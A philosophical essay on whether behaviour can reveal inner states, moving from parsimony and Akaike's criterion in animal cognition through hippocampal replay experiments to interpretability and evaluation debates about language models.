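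So we need a reason to think that economy is evidence. Sober, in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, finds one in a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. Akaike asked how well a model will predict new data after someone has fitted its parameters to old data. He proved, from fairly general assumptions, that an unbiased estimate is

log-likelihood − k.

The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the old data, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. Akaike's criterion is to prefer the model with the higher score.

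The penalty corrects for the expected amount of overfitting. When a modeller adjusts a parameter to fit the data, some of the random variation in the data gets fitted too. On average, this raises the log-likelihood of the old data by about half a unit per parameter and lowers the log-likelihood of an equally large set of new data by about the same amount, because the random variation doesn't recur. The fit to the old data therefore overstates the fit to new data by about one unit per parameter.

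Only parameters count towards a model's complexity, not causes or links. Sober gives an example from genetics, in which an animal's chance of survival rises by the same amount for each favourable gene variant it carries. This model has two parameters whether it covers three genes or three hundred.

### Eight units of log-likelihood

Suppose the experimenter tests only one of the five responses on each trial. The open table then has 20 parameters, one for each combination of treatment and response. If thirst is a matter of chance, the thirst model has 14. Four are the probabilities that each treatment makes the rat thirsty, and the other ten are the probabilities of each response in a thirsty rat and in one that isn't thirsty.

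The data can fix only 12 of the model's 14 parameters. Suppose withholding water is the most effective treatment and makes the rat thirsty with probability 0.8, while the hot room is the least effective and does so with probability 0.2. A thirsty rat presses with probability 0.9 and any other rat with probability 0.1. The rat then presses on 74 per cent of trials without water and 26 per cent in the hot room. We would get the same figures if withholding water always made the rat thirsty, the hot room never did, and the two probabilities of pressing were 0.74 and 0.26. We can rescale the probabilities for all the treatments and responses together in this way without changing any prediction. Like a temperature scale, the model has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit, so two of its parameters are conventions. Sober points out that Akaike's criterion requires a unique best-fitting value for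 every parameter, so we have to settle the conventions first and set k at 12.

The table has eight more parameters than the thirst model, so it gets the better score only if its log-likelihood is more than 8 units higher, which means its best version must make the data more than e⁸, or about 3,000, times as probable. If the thirst model is correct and there are plenty of data, the table gains about 4 units on average by fitting chance patterns, and it gains more than 8 in only about 4 per cent of experiments. A modeller who forgot the conventions would set the threshold at 6 and wrongly prefer the table about 15 per cent of the time.

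Sober makes a similar comparison for the chimpanzees that competed for food. If a chimpanzee's choice depends only on whether it believes its rival saw the food, the model has two parameters. If the chimpanzee has separate beliefs about opaque barriers, transparent barriers and who was present, the model has six, so it has to fit better by more than 4 units. Sober did not calculate the scores from the published results. He had to assume that each situation always produces the belief in question, because he saw no other way to make the parameters identifiable.

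Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, replies that a behaviour-reading ape could group the situations by whether the rival had a direct line of gaze to the food, as Lurz proposed, and its model would then need no more parameters than the mind-reader's. *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015) agrees that Sober's approach fails here, but proposes applying the criterion to the models that apes themselves have of each other. An ape with fewer parameters to learn might predict its rivals better, which would be a reason for mind-reading to evolve.

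### What a better score shows

Akaike's criterion estimates how accurately a fitted model will predict new data of the same kind, not how likely the model is to be true. As Sober stresses, a model known to be false can be expected to predict better than a true one if the true one has too many parameters for the data available.

The best model also depends on what the researcher wants to predict. Keith Jensen and colleagues concluded in 2006 that chimpanzees chose only for their own gain when they could deliver food to others, though two of the six animals showed possible signs of altruism. A model that assumes selfishness could best predict the behaviour of the group as a whole, even if a different model works better for some individuals.

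Sober nevertheless thinks that a better score is informative about reality, because it also estimates how close a fitted model is to the truth. But the score estimates how close the model's probabilities for observations are to the true ones, and the thirst model's 12 numbers can be read as describing only behaviour. If we treat the five response probabilities after each treatment as a point in five-dimensional space, the thirst model is equivalent to the claim that the four points lie on a straight line. Specifying the two outermost points takes ten numbers, and each of the other two takes one more for its position along the line. A behaviourist can claim that the points lie on a line without mentioning thirst, and her model will get the same score.

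If the thirst model won, the experimenter would still have discovered that the four treatments differ in only one respect, as far as these responses are concerned. If a fifth treatment belongs on the same line, she can measure its effect on lever pressing and use that to work out its effect on the other four responses. With the open table she would need five new measurements.

A winning model has also only been shown to do better than the others in the comparison. Ostwald and colleagues simulate data from known models and see whether their analysis recovers the right one, to check that it can tell the candidates apart. Belot (2016), in *Sober as a Judge*, has doubts about the whole strategy of defending parsimony by showing that model-selection criteria perform well as data accumulate without limit.

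### Two responses on the same trial

The experimenter can learn more by recording two responses together. Sober argues that data on one stimulus and one response can't show whether an inner variable lies between them, but that data on two responses sometimes can. Let q be the probability that a given treatment makes the rat thirsty. Let u₁ and u₂ be the probabilities of pressing and drinking in a thirsty rat, and v₁ and v₂ those in a rat that isn't thirsty. If the two responses are independent given thirst, then

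P(both) − P(pressing) × P(drinking) = q(1 − q)(u₁ − v₁)(u₂ − v₂).

If the treatment instead acts on each response separately, the difference is zero. For the employee's lateness and forgotten lunches after parties, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 3.8 percentage points, which is how much more often the two occurred together than expected by chance.

The difference is also zero when q is 0 or 1, so the test works only if the treatment does not fully determine whether the rat is thirsty. Sober, by contrast, assumed when comparing the chimpanzee models that the situation determines what the ape believes.

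When all five responses are recorded together, they have 32 possible combinations, so a completely open table now needs 31 probabilities for each treatment, or 124 in all. The thirst model still has 14 parameters, and the data now generally determine all of them. To be preferred, the open table would have to fit better than the thirst model by more than 110 units.

In *The Epistemologies of Parsimony*, a review in a journal of behaviour analysis, Smith (2017) accepts that an experiment of this type could refute the thesis that environmental variables alone account for the probability of learned responses. Smith adds that behaviour analysts would want to see real data, and that their research programme doesn't depend on the thesis. They could also explain a correlation in other ways. Pressing the lever might itself prompt the rat to drink, or the experimenter might have pooled results from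 bold and timid rats with different histories.

Sober suggested combining two chimpanzee tasks that Alicia Melis and colleagues reported in 2006. Chimpanzees stealing food preferred an opaque tunnel to a clear one in one task, and a silent trapdoor to a noisy one in the other. If an ape thinks about what the experimenter will notice, its choice in one task should help predict its choice in the other. Andrews objects that an ape could connect the tasks through the idea of being detected, which needn't involve minds, since litmus paper detects acid. A correlation would then be evidence of a shared inner variable but wouldn't show what that variable represents.

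### Morgan's canon

Comparative psychologists have long followed a rule that conflicts with Whiten's argument. In an 1894 textbook, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan told them never to attribute an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. By this rule, known as Morgan's canon, we should prefer twenty separate links to one belief about what a rival knows, so long as the links fit the behaviour. Akaike's criterion does not support this preference, because it penalises the number of parameters regardless of their kind. Sober concludes that a higher faculty can sometimes make a model simpler overall.

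The canon could instead be a claim about priors, that animals are more likely to lack a higher faculty than to have one. Sober compares this to assuming, before looking, that a basket is more likely to hold one apple than two. Either claim might be true, but we would need to know something about animals or baskets to justify it.

Morgan had an argument of this sort. According to Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, he assumed that any animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty already produces all the useful behaviour, the higher one would add no advantage. But a higher faculty might produce the same behaviour with less learning, which is the advantage Whiten had in mind.

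Morgan did not present the canon as a preference for simplicity. He warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth" (quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on the canon). The simpler explanation can also be the one that credits an animal with a higher mental faculty. The primatologist Frans de Waal argued that if people and chimpanzees comfort their young in similar ways, the explanation that both feel empathy requires fewer evolutionary changes. In practice the canon may matter less than philosophers think. In a 2025 survey of more than 200 comparative psychologists, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues found that researchers didn't seem to use it to distinguish associative learning from cognition.

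### Predicting choices without a theory of cognition

If prediction is the goal, a researcher can train a flexible model on a lot of behavioural data without starting from a theory. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model called Centaur. They turned 160 psychology experiments into text, including the instructions and more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. They then trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, to predict each choice from the text before it.

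Akaike's criterion is no use for a model of this size, so the researchers tested Centaur on people whose data they had left out of the training. Centaur gave the choices these people made a geometric mean probability of about 64 per cent. The figure was about 57 per cent for cognitive models designed for the particular experiments, and about 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. Centaur did better than the cognitive models in almost every experiment.

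Centaur also predicted choices in the magic-carpet version of the two-step game, although its training data included the game only with a spaceship story. So it supplies something like the rule about sentence meaning that a behaviourist would need here, but in a form nobody can write down.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition", because it proposes no cognitive mechanisms and could in principle fit any kind of behaviour, including data that don't come from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that if we compared only outputs, we would rate a system with cognition and one without it as equal. It argues that Centaur's supporters assume without argument that matching function is enough.

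Other critics tested Centaur outside its training. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall 256 digits, where people manage about seven, and could produce reaction times of one millisecond. When Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed or altered the instructions in several tasks, Centaur's predictions got worse, but in some tasks they were still better than the cognitive models'. This suggests that Centaur relies partly on patterns in the choices and not on understanding the task. These failures matter more than the complaint about mechanisms because they show that Centaur doesn't accurately predict all human behaviour.

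Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar took the opposite approach in 2025, using recurrent neural networks with only one to four units. Each unit holds a number, which the network updates after each choice and its outcome. They trained separate networks for individual animals and people in six reward-learning tasks, including versions of the two-step game, and tested them on trials not used in training. The networks often predicted choices better than standard cognitive models and as well as much larger networks.

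With so few units, a researcher can see what a network has learned by plotting how each outcome changes its preference. In a simple reinforcement learner the plot is a straight line, but some of the networks produced curves, so their speed of learning depended on how strong the preference already was. The method needs many trials from each subject, because even a two-unit network has dozens of adjustable weights, several times as many as a typical learning model. People usually complete too few trials, so the researchers had to train a larger network on many people first and then train the small ones to imitate it.

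The tiny networks suit Staddon's theoretical behaviourism very well. Their units summarise past choices and rewards in a few numbers, and nothing in the training requires those numbers to represent anything. A cognitivist can also call the numbers beliefs about which option is better. The networks' success counts against the learning rules they outperformed, and against the idea that each history needs its own row in a table. Behaviourists and cognitivists can both accept that result.

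Centaur's success supports the prediction claim, since it predicted behaviour better than the cognitive models even though its makers proposed no inner process. It gives less support to the claim that psychologists don't need inner states to explain behaviour. Binz and colleagues themselves used Centaur to look for a theory. In an experiment on choosing between products, they identified the choices that Centaur predicted well but a simple model of decision strategies did not. They used those choices to improve the simple model until it predicted about as well as Centaur.

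Centaur also does not give behaviourists the explanation they were looking for. Skinner wanted to know which features of a person's history control a response, and an accurate prediction from a model with 70 billion parameters does not identify those features.

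## Does looking inside the system settle the question?

Suppose the employee next to the student house agrees to wear a sleep tracker. Her manager would have needed about 30,000 mornings to tell whether she sleeps badly after 60 per cent of parties or only 50 per cent by counting how often all three mishaps coincided. With an accurate tracker he needs about 100, because he can count the bad nights directly.

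In general, write n for a measurement of the organism's inside. A model with a hidden state m now has to give a probability to the measurement and the response together:

P(n, r | s) = Σₘ P(m | s) × P(n, r | s, m).

Models that make the same predictions about r can make different predictions about n. Anderson allowed for this in his argument about mental images by making an exception for decisive physiological data.

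An inner measurement can also test the claim that psychologists do not need inner states to predict behaviour. If the manager knows only that there was a party, he gives the employee a 0.34 probability of being late. Once he also knows from the tracker how she slept, he revises this to 0.5 or 0.1. The tracker would not improve his prediction if s already contained everything relevant. A behaviourist can answer that s left out too much, and look for whatever makes some parties more disruptive than others, such as an open window. Until the behaviourist finds it, the manager can predict better with the tracker than from the record alone.

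One difficulty is that a tracker records movement and pulse, so the manager has to assume how these relate to bad sleep. If he doesn't know how often the tracker is wrong, bad sleep is still a latent variable, and the reading is another observed quantity that depends on it. The other difficulty is that the algebra works for measurements as well as responses, so a theorist can always add a further hidden state behind both. Looking inside can confirm or refute a particular hidden state, but not the claim that there is another one behind everything measured so far.

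### Decoding, use and intervention

Bad sleep doesn't become a representation when somebody measures it. Researchers who think that activity in a brain or an artificial network represents something try to show up to three things:

1. Decoding: an observer can work out some fact about the world from the activity.
2. Use: what the system does later depends on the activity.
3. Intervention: changing the activity changes behaviour in the way its supposed content predicts.

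Decoding is the easiest evidence of representation to obtain, and the weakest. *Are Neurocognitive Representations 'Small Cakes'?* (Guest and Martin, 2025) gives the example of a brick in an outside wall. The brick's temperature and moisture correlate with the weather, so anyone with the right instruments could decode the weather from it, but few people would say that the brick represents the weather.

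Evidence that the brain uses a pattern of activity rules out cases like the brick, but few others. Disconnecting a car's battery silences the radio, though the battery doesn't stand for music. The observer's decoder may also detect one feature of the activity while the rest of the brain responds to another.

An experimenter can test what a pattern of brain activity represents by producing it herself. Suppose that in a hungry rat the pattern means there is food on the left. If she produces it when the food is on the right, the rat should go left. But the stimulation might simply force a left turn, so she should repeat the experiment with a rat that has eaten its fill. That rat should no longer act on information about food, but it should still turn left if the stimulation forces it to. Adams and Dickinson used the same reasoning when they made rats averse to a food.

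### Cells that fire in one place

In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky found a possible location for the map that Tolman proposed rats have in their heads. They recorded from the hippocampus, a part of the brain that mammals need for navigation and some kinds of memory. Eight of the 76 cells they recorded fired when the rat was in a particular part of its surroundings (Gridchyn, 2018, *Reactivation content is important for consolidation of spatial memory*). Researchers now call these place cells. They fire whichever way the animal enters the place, in the dark as well as the light, so no single sight controls them.

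In 1993 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded many place cells at once and worked out where a rat was from their firing. The usual method is Bayes's rule. Suppose one cell fires on average 2 times in a quarter of a second when the rat is at the north end of a track and 0.5 times when it is at the south end, and a second cell does the reverse. If the firing varies at random around an average μ, the probability of k spikes is

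e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!.

In one quarter of a second, the first cell fires twice and the second doesn't fire. The probability of this is about 0.164 at the north end and 0.010 at the south end. If the rat spends equal time at both ends, the probability that it is now at the north end is therefore 94 per cent.

The calculation multiplies the probabilities for the two cells, so it assumes that they are conditionally independent given the rat's position. Gridchyn says that this isn't entirely true of place cells, but that allowing for the links between pairs of cells improves accuracy only slightly and often makes the decoding too slow to do in real time.

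While a rat rests or sleeps, place cells that fired together in a maze tend to fire together again. Much of this replay comes in bursts of 50 to 100 milliseconds that accompany fast ripples in the hippocampus's electrical activity. The rat is no longer in the maze, so current sights and smells from the maze can't explain the pattern. In 2010 David Dupret and colleagues found that the more often a rat's hippocampus replayed the location of some food, the better the rat later remembered it. In the notation above, n helped to predict r. But learning the location well might lead a rat both to replay it more and to remember it better, even if the replay had no effect on memory.

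### Interrupting the replay of one board

The review *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* describes rats that had to learn where food was in a maze with eight arms. Experimenters used electric pulses to interrupt some rats' ripples during sleep, and these rats learned more slowly than rats that received the pulses between ripples. So something about ripples matters for learning, but interrupting all of them can't show whether their content matters.

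Gridchyn, Schönenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Assembly-specific disruption of hippocampal replay leads to selective memory deficit*, tested whether the content of replay matters by interrupting the replay of one place and sparing that of another. Gridchyn's thesis describes the method in detail. Four rats searched for food on two round boards, each 120 centimetres across and full of small holes. The surroundings of the two boards looked different. Every day the food was in a new hole on each board, and the rats usually learned both locations within two or three trials.

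The rats then rested for four hours while a computer program compared each burst of hippocampal activity with the patterns it had recorded on the two boards. Each day, the experimenters randomly chose one board as the target and the other as the control. If a burst clearly matched the control board, the program let it continue. Otherwise it triggered a pulse of light, which disrupted the burst because a virus had made the hippocampal cells sensitive to light. The pulses therefore interrupted ambiguous bursts as well as clear replays of the target board.

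Afterwards the rats searched each board for three minutes with no food on it. On 18 of 21 days, they spent a larger share of the time near the correct hole on the control board than on the target board. On 15 days they also crossed the correct area more often on the control board, and on two days the boards tied. Once the food was put back, they took a more direct first route to it on the control board on 16 days.

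The experiment was well controlled because each rat learned both boards and slept through one rest period, so any harm from surgery, light or disturbed sleep should have affected memory for both. The experimenters had also predicted which memory would suffer. The results are good evidence that the rats used the replayed activity, and that its effect depended on which board it related to.

It is weaker evidence about exactly what the replay stood for. The rats would have done worse on the target board whether the replay stood for one hole in it or for the whole board. There were only four rats, and the amount of disruption to the cells barely predicted how much a rat forgot. The correlation was about 0.12 for two measures of memory and not significant for the third.

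The recordings also changed the researchers' view of what replay does. During the failed searches, the place cells that had marked the food on the target board no longer fired as before, but the same combination marked it again once the rats had relearned the location. IST Austria's *The librarian of memory* (2020) quotes Jozsef Csicsvari, who led the group, as concluding that the memory had survived and the rats had been unable to retrieve it. Behaviour alone would hardly have suggested this, since a rat searches in the wrong places whether it has lost the memory or can't retrieve it.

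Activating neurons tests what their activity represents more directly than silencing them does. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) identified place cells for important locations in a virtual environment and used light to switch on a small number of them. This was enough to bias what the animals did in a memory task.

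Other results make the role of replay less clear. In *Optogenetically Blocking Sharp Wave Ripple Events in Sleep Does Not Interfere*, Kovács, O'Neill and colleagues (2016) blocked ripples after animals had explored a new place, and the animals' place cells still formed a stable map of it. In *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, Deceuninck and Kloosterman (2024) interrupted ripples while rats were awake and found no effect on their memory for places. But *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema* (2026) reports that interrupting ripples during rest interfered with fast learning in another four rats.

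Part of the trouble may be that ripples and replay are different. Widloski and Foster (2025), in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, found that replay can occur without ripples. An experiment that blocks ripples may therefore leave some replay intact, and any harm it causes may not be due to lost replay. This is less of a concern for Gridchyn's program, which selected bursts by their content.

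People also use cognitive maps to explain some behaviour that doesn't require the hippocampus. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) describes animals that could still take new routes to a familiar goal when their hippocampus wasn't functional, so a map in the hippocampus wasn't guiding them.

### Methods that fail on a computer chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience would explain a device that people already understand. They simulated every transistor of an old computer chip while it ran the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated the games as its behaviour.

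Some transistors switched on and off in step with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, much as some brain cells respond to brightness. Engineers know that these transistors have no direct role in setting the brightness. Jonas and Kording also removed transistors one at a time. Removing some made no difference, removing others stopped all three games, and removing a few stopped only one game. A transistor whose removal stops only *Donkey Kong* performs some simple operation, such as a step in adding two numbers, that is not specific to that game, so calling it a Donkey Kong transistor would be misleading.

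The study gives strong reason not to infer content from decoding, or from damage that affects just one task. Chips and brains are built very differently, and losing one brain cell rarely stops an animal from doing anything, so the method of removing single parts is less relevant to brains. But the misleading correlations with brightness could arise in any complicated system.

This objection applies less to Gridchyn and colleagues' experiment, because they decoded the activity first and used the result to predict which memory would be impaired. Jonas and Kording had to remove a transistor to learn which game needed it, because they could not have predicted this from the correlations with brightness.

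### Who reads the map?

Guest and Martin think neuroscientists make a deeper mistake. Their title comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who remarked that a recipe for cake can't list a cake as an ingredient, not even a small one. If a rat finds its food because something in its brain consults a map, then whatever reads the map needs the abilities the map was supposed to explain. A second map can't explain those abilities, because it would need a reader too.

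They say that in practice the scientist does the reading. The experimenter decides which landmarks or locations matter, looks for activity that correlates with them and interprets the result as a map. They argue that such a correlation is partly guaranteed because the structure was already in the task. They think a theory should explain place cells, and they regard "cognitive map" as a label for the ability to navigate or another name for the hippocampus. The behaviourist Edwin Guthrie made a similar objection to Tolman in 1935, saying that charts don't control the movements of a ship.

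Much of this fits the evidence from rats. A program outside the rat's head distinguished the two boards, and the experiment does not show that any part of the brain makes the same comparison. *A hippocampus-accumbens code guides goal-directed appetitive behavior* (2024) acknowledges that surprisingly little is known about how information in the hippocampus becomes action. An explanation that mentions the map is incomplete until somebody shows how this happens.

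However, the argument is mainly about correlations, whereas the pulses of light caused rats to search worse on one board but not the other. This would have happened even if nobody had thought of the activity as a map. A map also doesn't need an intelligent reader. A thermostat responds to the bend in a strip of metal without understanding temperature, and simple mechanisms in a brain could likewise respond to a pattern of firing. Guest and Martin don't want to abolish cognitive maps altogether, but they ask researchers who keep the idea to specify which computations the supposed map takes part in.

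### Physiology or mental states?

A behaviourist can accept every result about place cells and still deny that any of them concerns the mind. On this view, Gridchyn studied cells, electricity and light, which belong to physiology. Skinner expected physiologists to eventually discover what happens inside an organism between its past experience and its present behaviour. He thought their findings would complete a science of behaviour rather than replace it.

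The recordings undermine one of Skinner's arguments for leaving inner events out. Vorobeva, Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly (2025), in *Behavioral Evidence is Still Insufficient to Identify Consciousness*, quote his 1969 complaint that researchers who study mental processes have turned to inaccessible events, "some of them fictitious, others irrelevant". Replay is accessible with the right electrodes, and interrupting it changes what rats do. A behaviourist who still calls replay irrelevant must mean irrelevant to a science that deals only with the environment.

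Cognitivists can also accept that replay is physiology. They hold that some physical states are representations, just as some ink marks are sentences, so finding the physical state is not evidence against their view.

The better behaviourist reply is that the word "represents" adds nothing. We can say that certain cells fired together while the rat was on a board, that they fired together again during rest, and that the rat searched that board less well after somebody interrupted the firing during rest. This describes the whole experiment without saying that the activity was about anything.

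A cognitivist can answer that all these bursts are examples of the same thing because of their relation to a place. The program had to learn the patterns afresh for each rat, since different rats have different cells, and the pattern for a board in one rat need not look like the pattern for the same board in another. So a general law about the bursts has to mention the place and can't just list cells and electrical events.

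But the behaviourist can mention the place too. She can define the relevant bursts by their history, as those that resemble the cells' activity when the rat was there. For this experiment, her definition works just as well.

Mistakes may be harder for a behaviourist to describe. If brain activity leads a rat to the wrong place, a cognitivist can say that the rat misremembered, but a behaviourist who treats the activity as merely an effect of past events can't call it right or wrong. *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials* (2021) found that replay increasingly ended at the location of the reward when rats were going to the correct place, but not when they made errors. We would expect this if rats use replay to remember where to go, but the researchers didn't alter replay, so the study doesn't show that replay guided the rats. Philosophers also disagree about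 what would make such activity represent the reward.

### Networks that researchers can inspect completely

Researchers can record every number in an artificial network, change any of them and run the network again from exactly the same state, which they cannot do with a brain. If complete access to a system's internals settled the dispute between behaviourism and cognitivism, it should do so for these networks.

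Adam Shai and colleagues used this access in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024). A transformer is the type of network behind most language models, and its residual stream is a list of numbers that each layer adds to and passes on. The researchers trained small transformers on sequences from artificial sources with hidden states, much like the person who drifts in and out of attention. They trained the networks only to predict the next symbol and gave them no information about the hidden states.

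An observer who knows how such a source works can track how probable each hidden state is. Shai and colleagues call this set of probabilities a belief state. For a source with three hidden states, the belief state is three numbers that add up to 1, which we can plot as a point inside a triangle. For one of their sources, the points for all possible histories form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

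The researchers then recorded the residual stream for every input and looked for weighted sums of its values that would give the three probabilities. The probabilities calculated this way formed a pattern that closely resembled the predicted fractal. The match was closer in networks that predicted the symbols better.

A network that predicts well must be sensitive to whatever in the past matters for the next symbol, so finding some of this information inside it isn't surprising. But a transformer receives the whole sequence at every step, so it could in principle calculate the chances of the next symbol and nothing else. With another source of symbols, different belief states sometimes give the same chances for the next symbol and differ only about later ones. The trained network distinguished such states.

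This finding is about decoding, and both sides can cite it as support. A belief state depends only on the symbols seen so far, so a behaviourist can call it a summary of the record, which is the kind of state Staddon allowed. A cognitivist can reply that the network containing it has inferred the hidden cause of its data.

Later work has clarified the mechanism but not which of these descriptions to choose. In 2025 Mateusz Piotrowski, Shai and others worked out how a transformer's layers calculate approximate belief states, and predicted in detail how the approximation would distort the pattern. This is the sort of computational account Guest and Martin ask for, and it doesn't involve anyone who reads the beliefs.

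In the same year, Paul Riechers, Thomas Elliott and Shai trained networks on sources that, like Jaeger's probability clock, no finite hidden Markov model can reproduce. The networks still arranged their activity in a few dimensions, as a compact model of such a source would. These sources gave the networks no finite list of hidden states to have beliefs about, so "prediction" is a better description of what the networks tracked than "belief about a hidden state". It may be the better description for the simpler networks too.

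### A board game inside a network

Researchers found evidence by changing the activity inside a network trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a square board, and each move turns over some of the opponent's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves, without giving it a picture of the board, and it learned to predict legal moves. They could decode which discs were on which squares from the network's activity. When they changed that activity so that the decoded board had a disc turned over, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

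Some of the altered boards could not be produced by any sequence of legal moves. For these boards, the behaviourist who appeals to replay can't define the activity as the kind that followed certain games. She can still define the activity for each square separately, since each square on its own has a history, and say that the network combines these activities. This is a reasonable answer, but her description now has a part for every square and rules for combining the parts, so it has the same structure as the cognitivist's model of the board.

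Friedman and Duede (2026) point out in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that the results also depend heavily on whether researchers label the discs by colour or by whose turn it is. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that simple weighted sums could recover which discs belonged to the player about to move, but worked poorly for black and white. This makes sense because whether a move is legal depends on which discs are the player's own. An investigator who had tried only the colours might have concluded that the network stored the board in a complicated form.

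### The dispute about evidence in 2026

Researchers who evaluate language models have recently taken up the old argument about behaviour. Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, traces their methods to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines think with a test of whether their conversation could pass for a person's. Konigsberg thinks such tests show what a model can do, but not whether it reasons or understands, because different processes can produce the same answers. He calls for evidence about internal processes as well as behaviour, a change like psychology's move from behaviourism to cognitivism.

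Konigsberg's main example is about school mathematics. Some older language models solved nearly all the problems in a standard test, but did much worse when researchers added an irrelevant sentence to each problem. He infers that the models had been matching problems to similar ones in their training, and says that researchers found this out only by going beyond behavioural evaluation. But the researchers changed the stimulus and counted correct responses, which a behaviourist could also have done. The example shows that the original test included too few kinds of problem.

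Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue for better behavioural tests because a score can hide how a result was achieved. Two negotiators can get the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats, and a score that records only the discount would not distinguish them. Cherep and colleagues also describe robot controllers that got the same scores in simulation, although one of them only ever ran its motors at full power, in one direction or the other, which could damage a real machine. They propose varying the situation and studying the sequence of actions, as a complement to examining the model's internals.

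Konigsberg's stronger argument comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who argued that a large enough table of stored answers could pass any test of behaviour. Vorobeva and colleagues apply the same argument to consciousness and conclude that behaviour can't be sufficient evidence for any inner property unless we assume something about the system that produces it.

Even a crude look inside a system can rule out a mechanism. A table of answers for adding any two 20-digit numbers would need about 10⁴⁰ entries, so a program that does these sums correctly with only a trillion numbers in its memory isn't using such a table. We can tell this without deciding what any of the numbers represents.

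Stefano Palminteri and Charley Wu take the opposite view from Vorobeva and colleagues. They argue that cognitive science has always inferred mental states from behaviour, and that this is acceptable because the inference is probabilistic rather than a proof. Vorobeva and colleagues answer that Bayes's rule can't make insufficient evidence sufficient. That is correct if the behaviour is equally probable under two hypotheses, but for most rival explanations it isn't.

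*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, argues that the relative weight of the two kinds of evidence depends on what we already know about the system. Psychologists have learned a lot about human attention, motivation and memory from decades of research, so they can allow for these when they interpret a person's mistake. We know much less about why a language model makes one.

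Suppose a model that recalls similar problems would fail an altered problem with probability 0.5, and a model that works problems out would fail it with probability 0.05. A failure then favours recall by 10 to 1. But suppose there is an even chance that something about the new wording trips up both kinds of model, so that each fails with probability 0.5. The probability that a model of the second kind fails rises to

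(0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.05) = 0.275,

and the same failure favours recall by less than 2 to 1. The paper concludes that behaviour is good evidence about how people think, but that for language models, internal evidence can separate hypotheses that behaviour can't.

The first half of this conclusion seems right, but the second depends on how well researchers understand the internal evidence, which is itself uncertain. Friedman and Duede discuss attempts to test whether language models have beliefs by training a small program, called a probe, to tell true sentences from false ones using only a model's internal activity. One probe worked on plain statements but failed when the sentences contained "not". Later probes did better, but most true sentences are also widely believed by experts, so a probe that seems to detect truth may be detecting expert opinion.

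Friedman and Duede add that a state that tracks truth still might not be a belief. A lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. We could tell the difference because she would drop the assumption when she left the court, whereas she would keep a belief until she met new evidence. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to observe a model's behaviour in many situations before they can say what its internal states are, and doubt that current probes are fine enough to make such distinctions. But researchers could also use probes in all those situations, so this is an argument for better experiments rather than for ignoring the model's internal states.

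They borrow an example from John Krakauer and colleagues, who made a similar case about neuroscience in 2017. Some fish find their way by sensing distortions in a weak electric field they produce. Researchers had studied how the fish's nervous system responds to electrical signals that cover the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that prey affects a small patch of skin, while signals across the whole body come mostly from other fish. When they then tested signals that covered only a small area, they found a filtering mechanism that had not appeared in the earlier recordings. Gridchyn's decoder also depended on behaviour, because it could recognise the replay of a board only after the rat had run on it.

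## If hidden states can be removed from a theory, is there a reason to keep them?

A behaviourist can accept that inner states exist and that researchers can measure some of them, yet still want to leave them out of psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, behaviourism in its fullest sense includes the claim that theories should eventually replace mental terms with behavioural ones. Two arguments from the 1950s seem to show that such a replacement is always possible.

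### Skinner's skipped link

In Chapter 3 of *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), Skinner describes a causal chain in which an experimenter withholds water from a rat, the rat becomes thirsty, and it drinks. If withholding water lawfully produces thirst, and thirst lawfully produces drinking, then a further law connects withholding water with drinking, and a psychologist can state it without mentioning thirst. Trying to change the rat's thirst directly gains her nothing. Skinner remarks that it is "no help to be told" to make an animal thirsty unless we also learn how. Once we know how, we already know how to make it drink.

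The logic is sound if the connections from water deprivation to thirst and from thirst to drinking are both lawful. If the same deprivation makes some rats thirsty but not others, a measurement of thirst will predict drinking better than the hours without water do, just as the employee's sleep tracker predicted her lateness better than the party did. Skinner allowed that a connection might fail in this way.

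His practical point is out of date. In 2015 Yuki Oka, Mingyu Ye and Charles Zuker used light to activate a group of brain cells in mice that had already drunk all they wanted, and the mice began drinking again within seconds. An experimenter can therefore act directly on the second link. A behaviourist can add the light to the list of things that make animals drink, but nobody would have tried it without first asking what thirst is.

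The argument also applies beyond psychology. A doctor could drop the virus from the chain from exposure to fever. We could even drop the withholding of water, since something caused the experimenter to withhold it. Skinner stopped at the environment because it was the part a psychologist could control, which is a practical reason rather than one based on the structure of laws.

### The theoretician's dilemma

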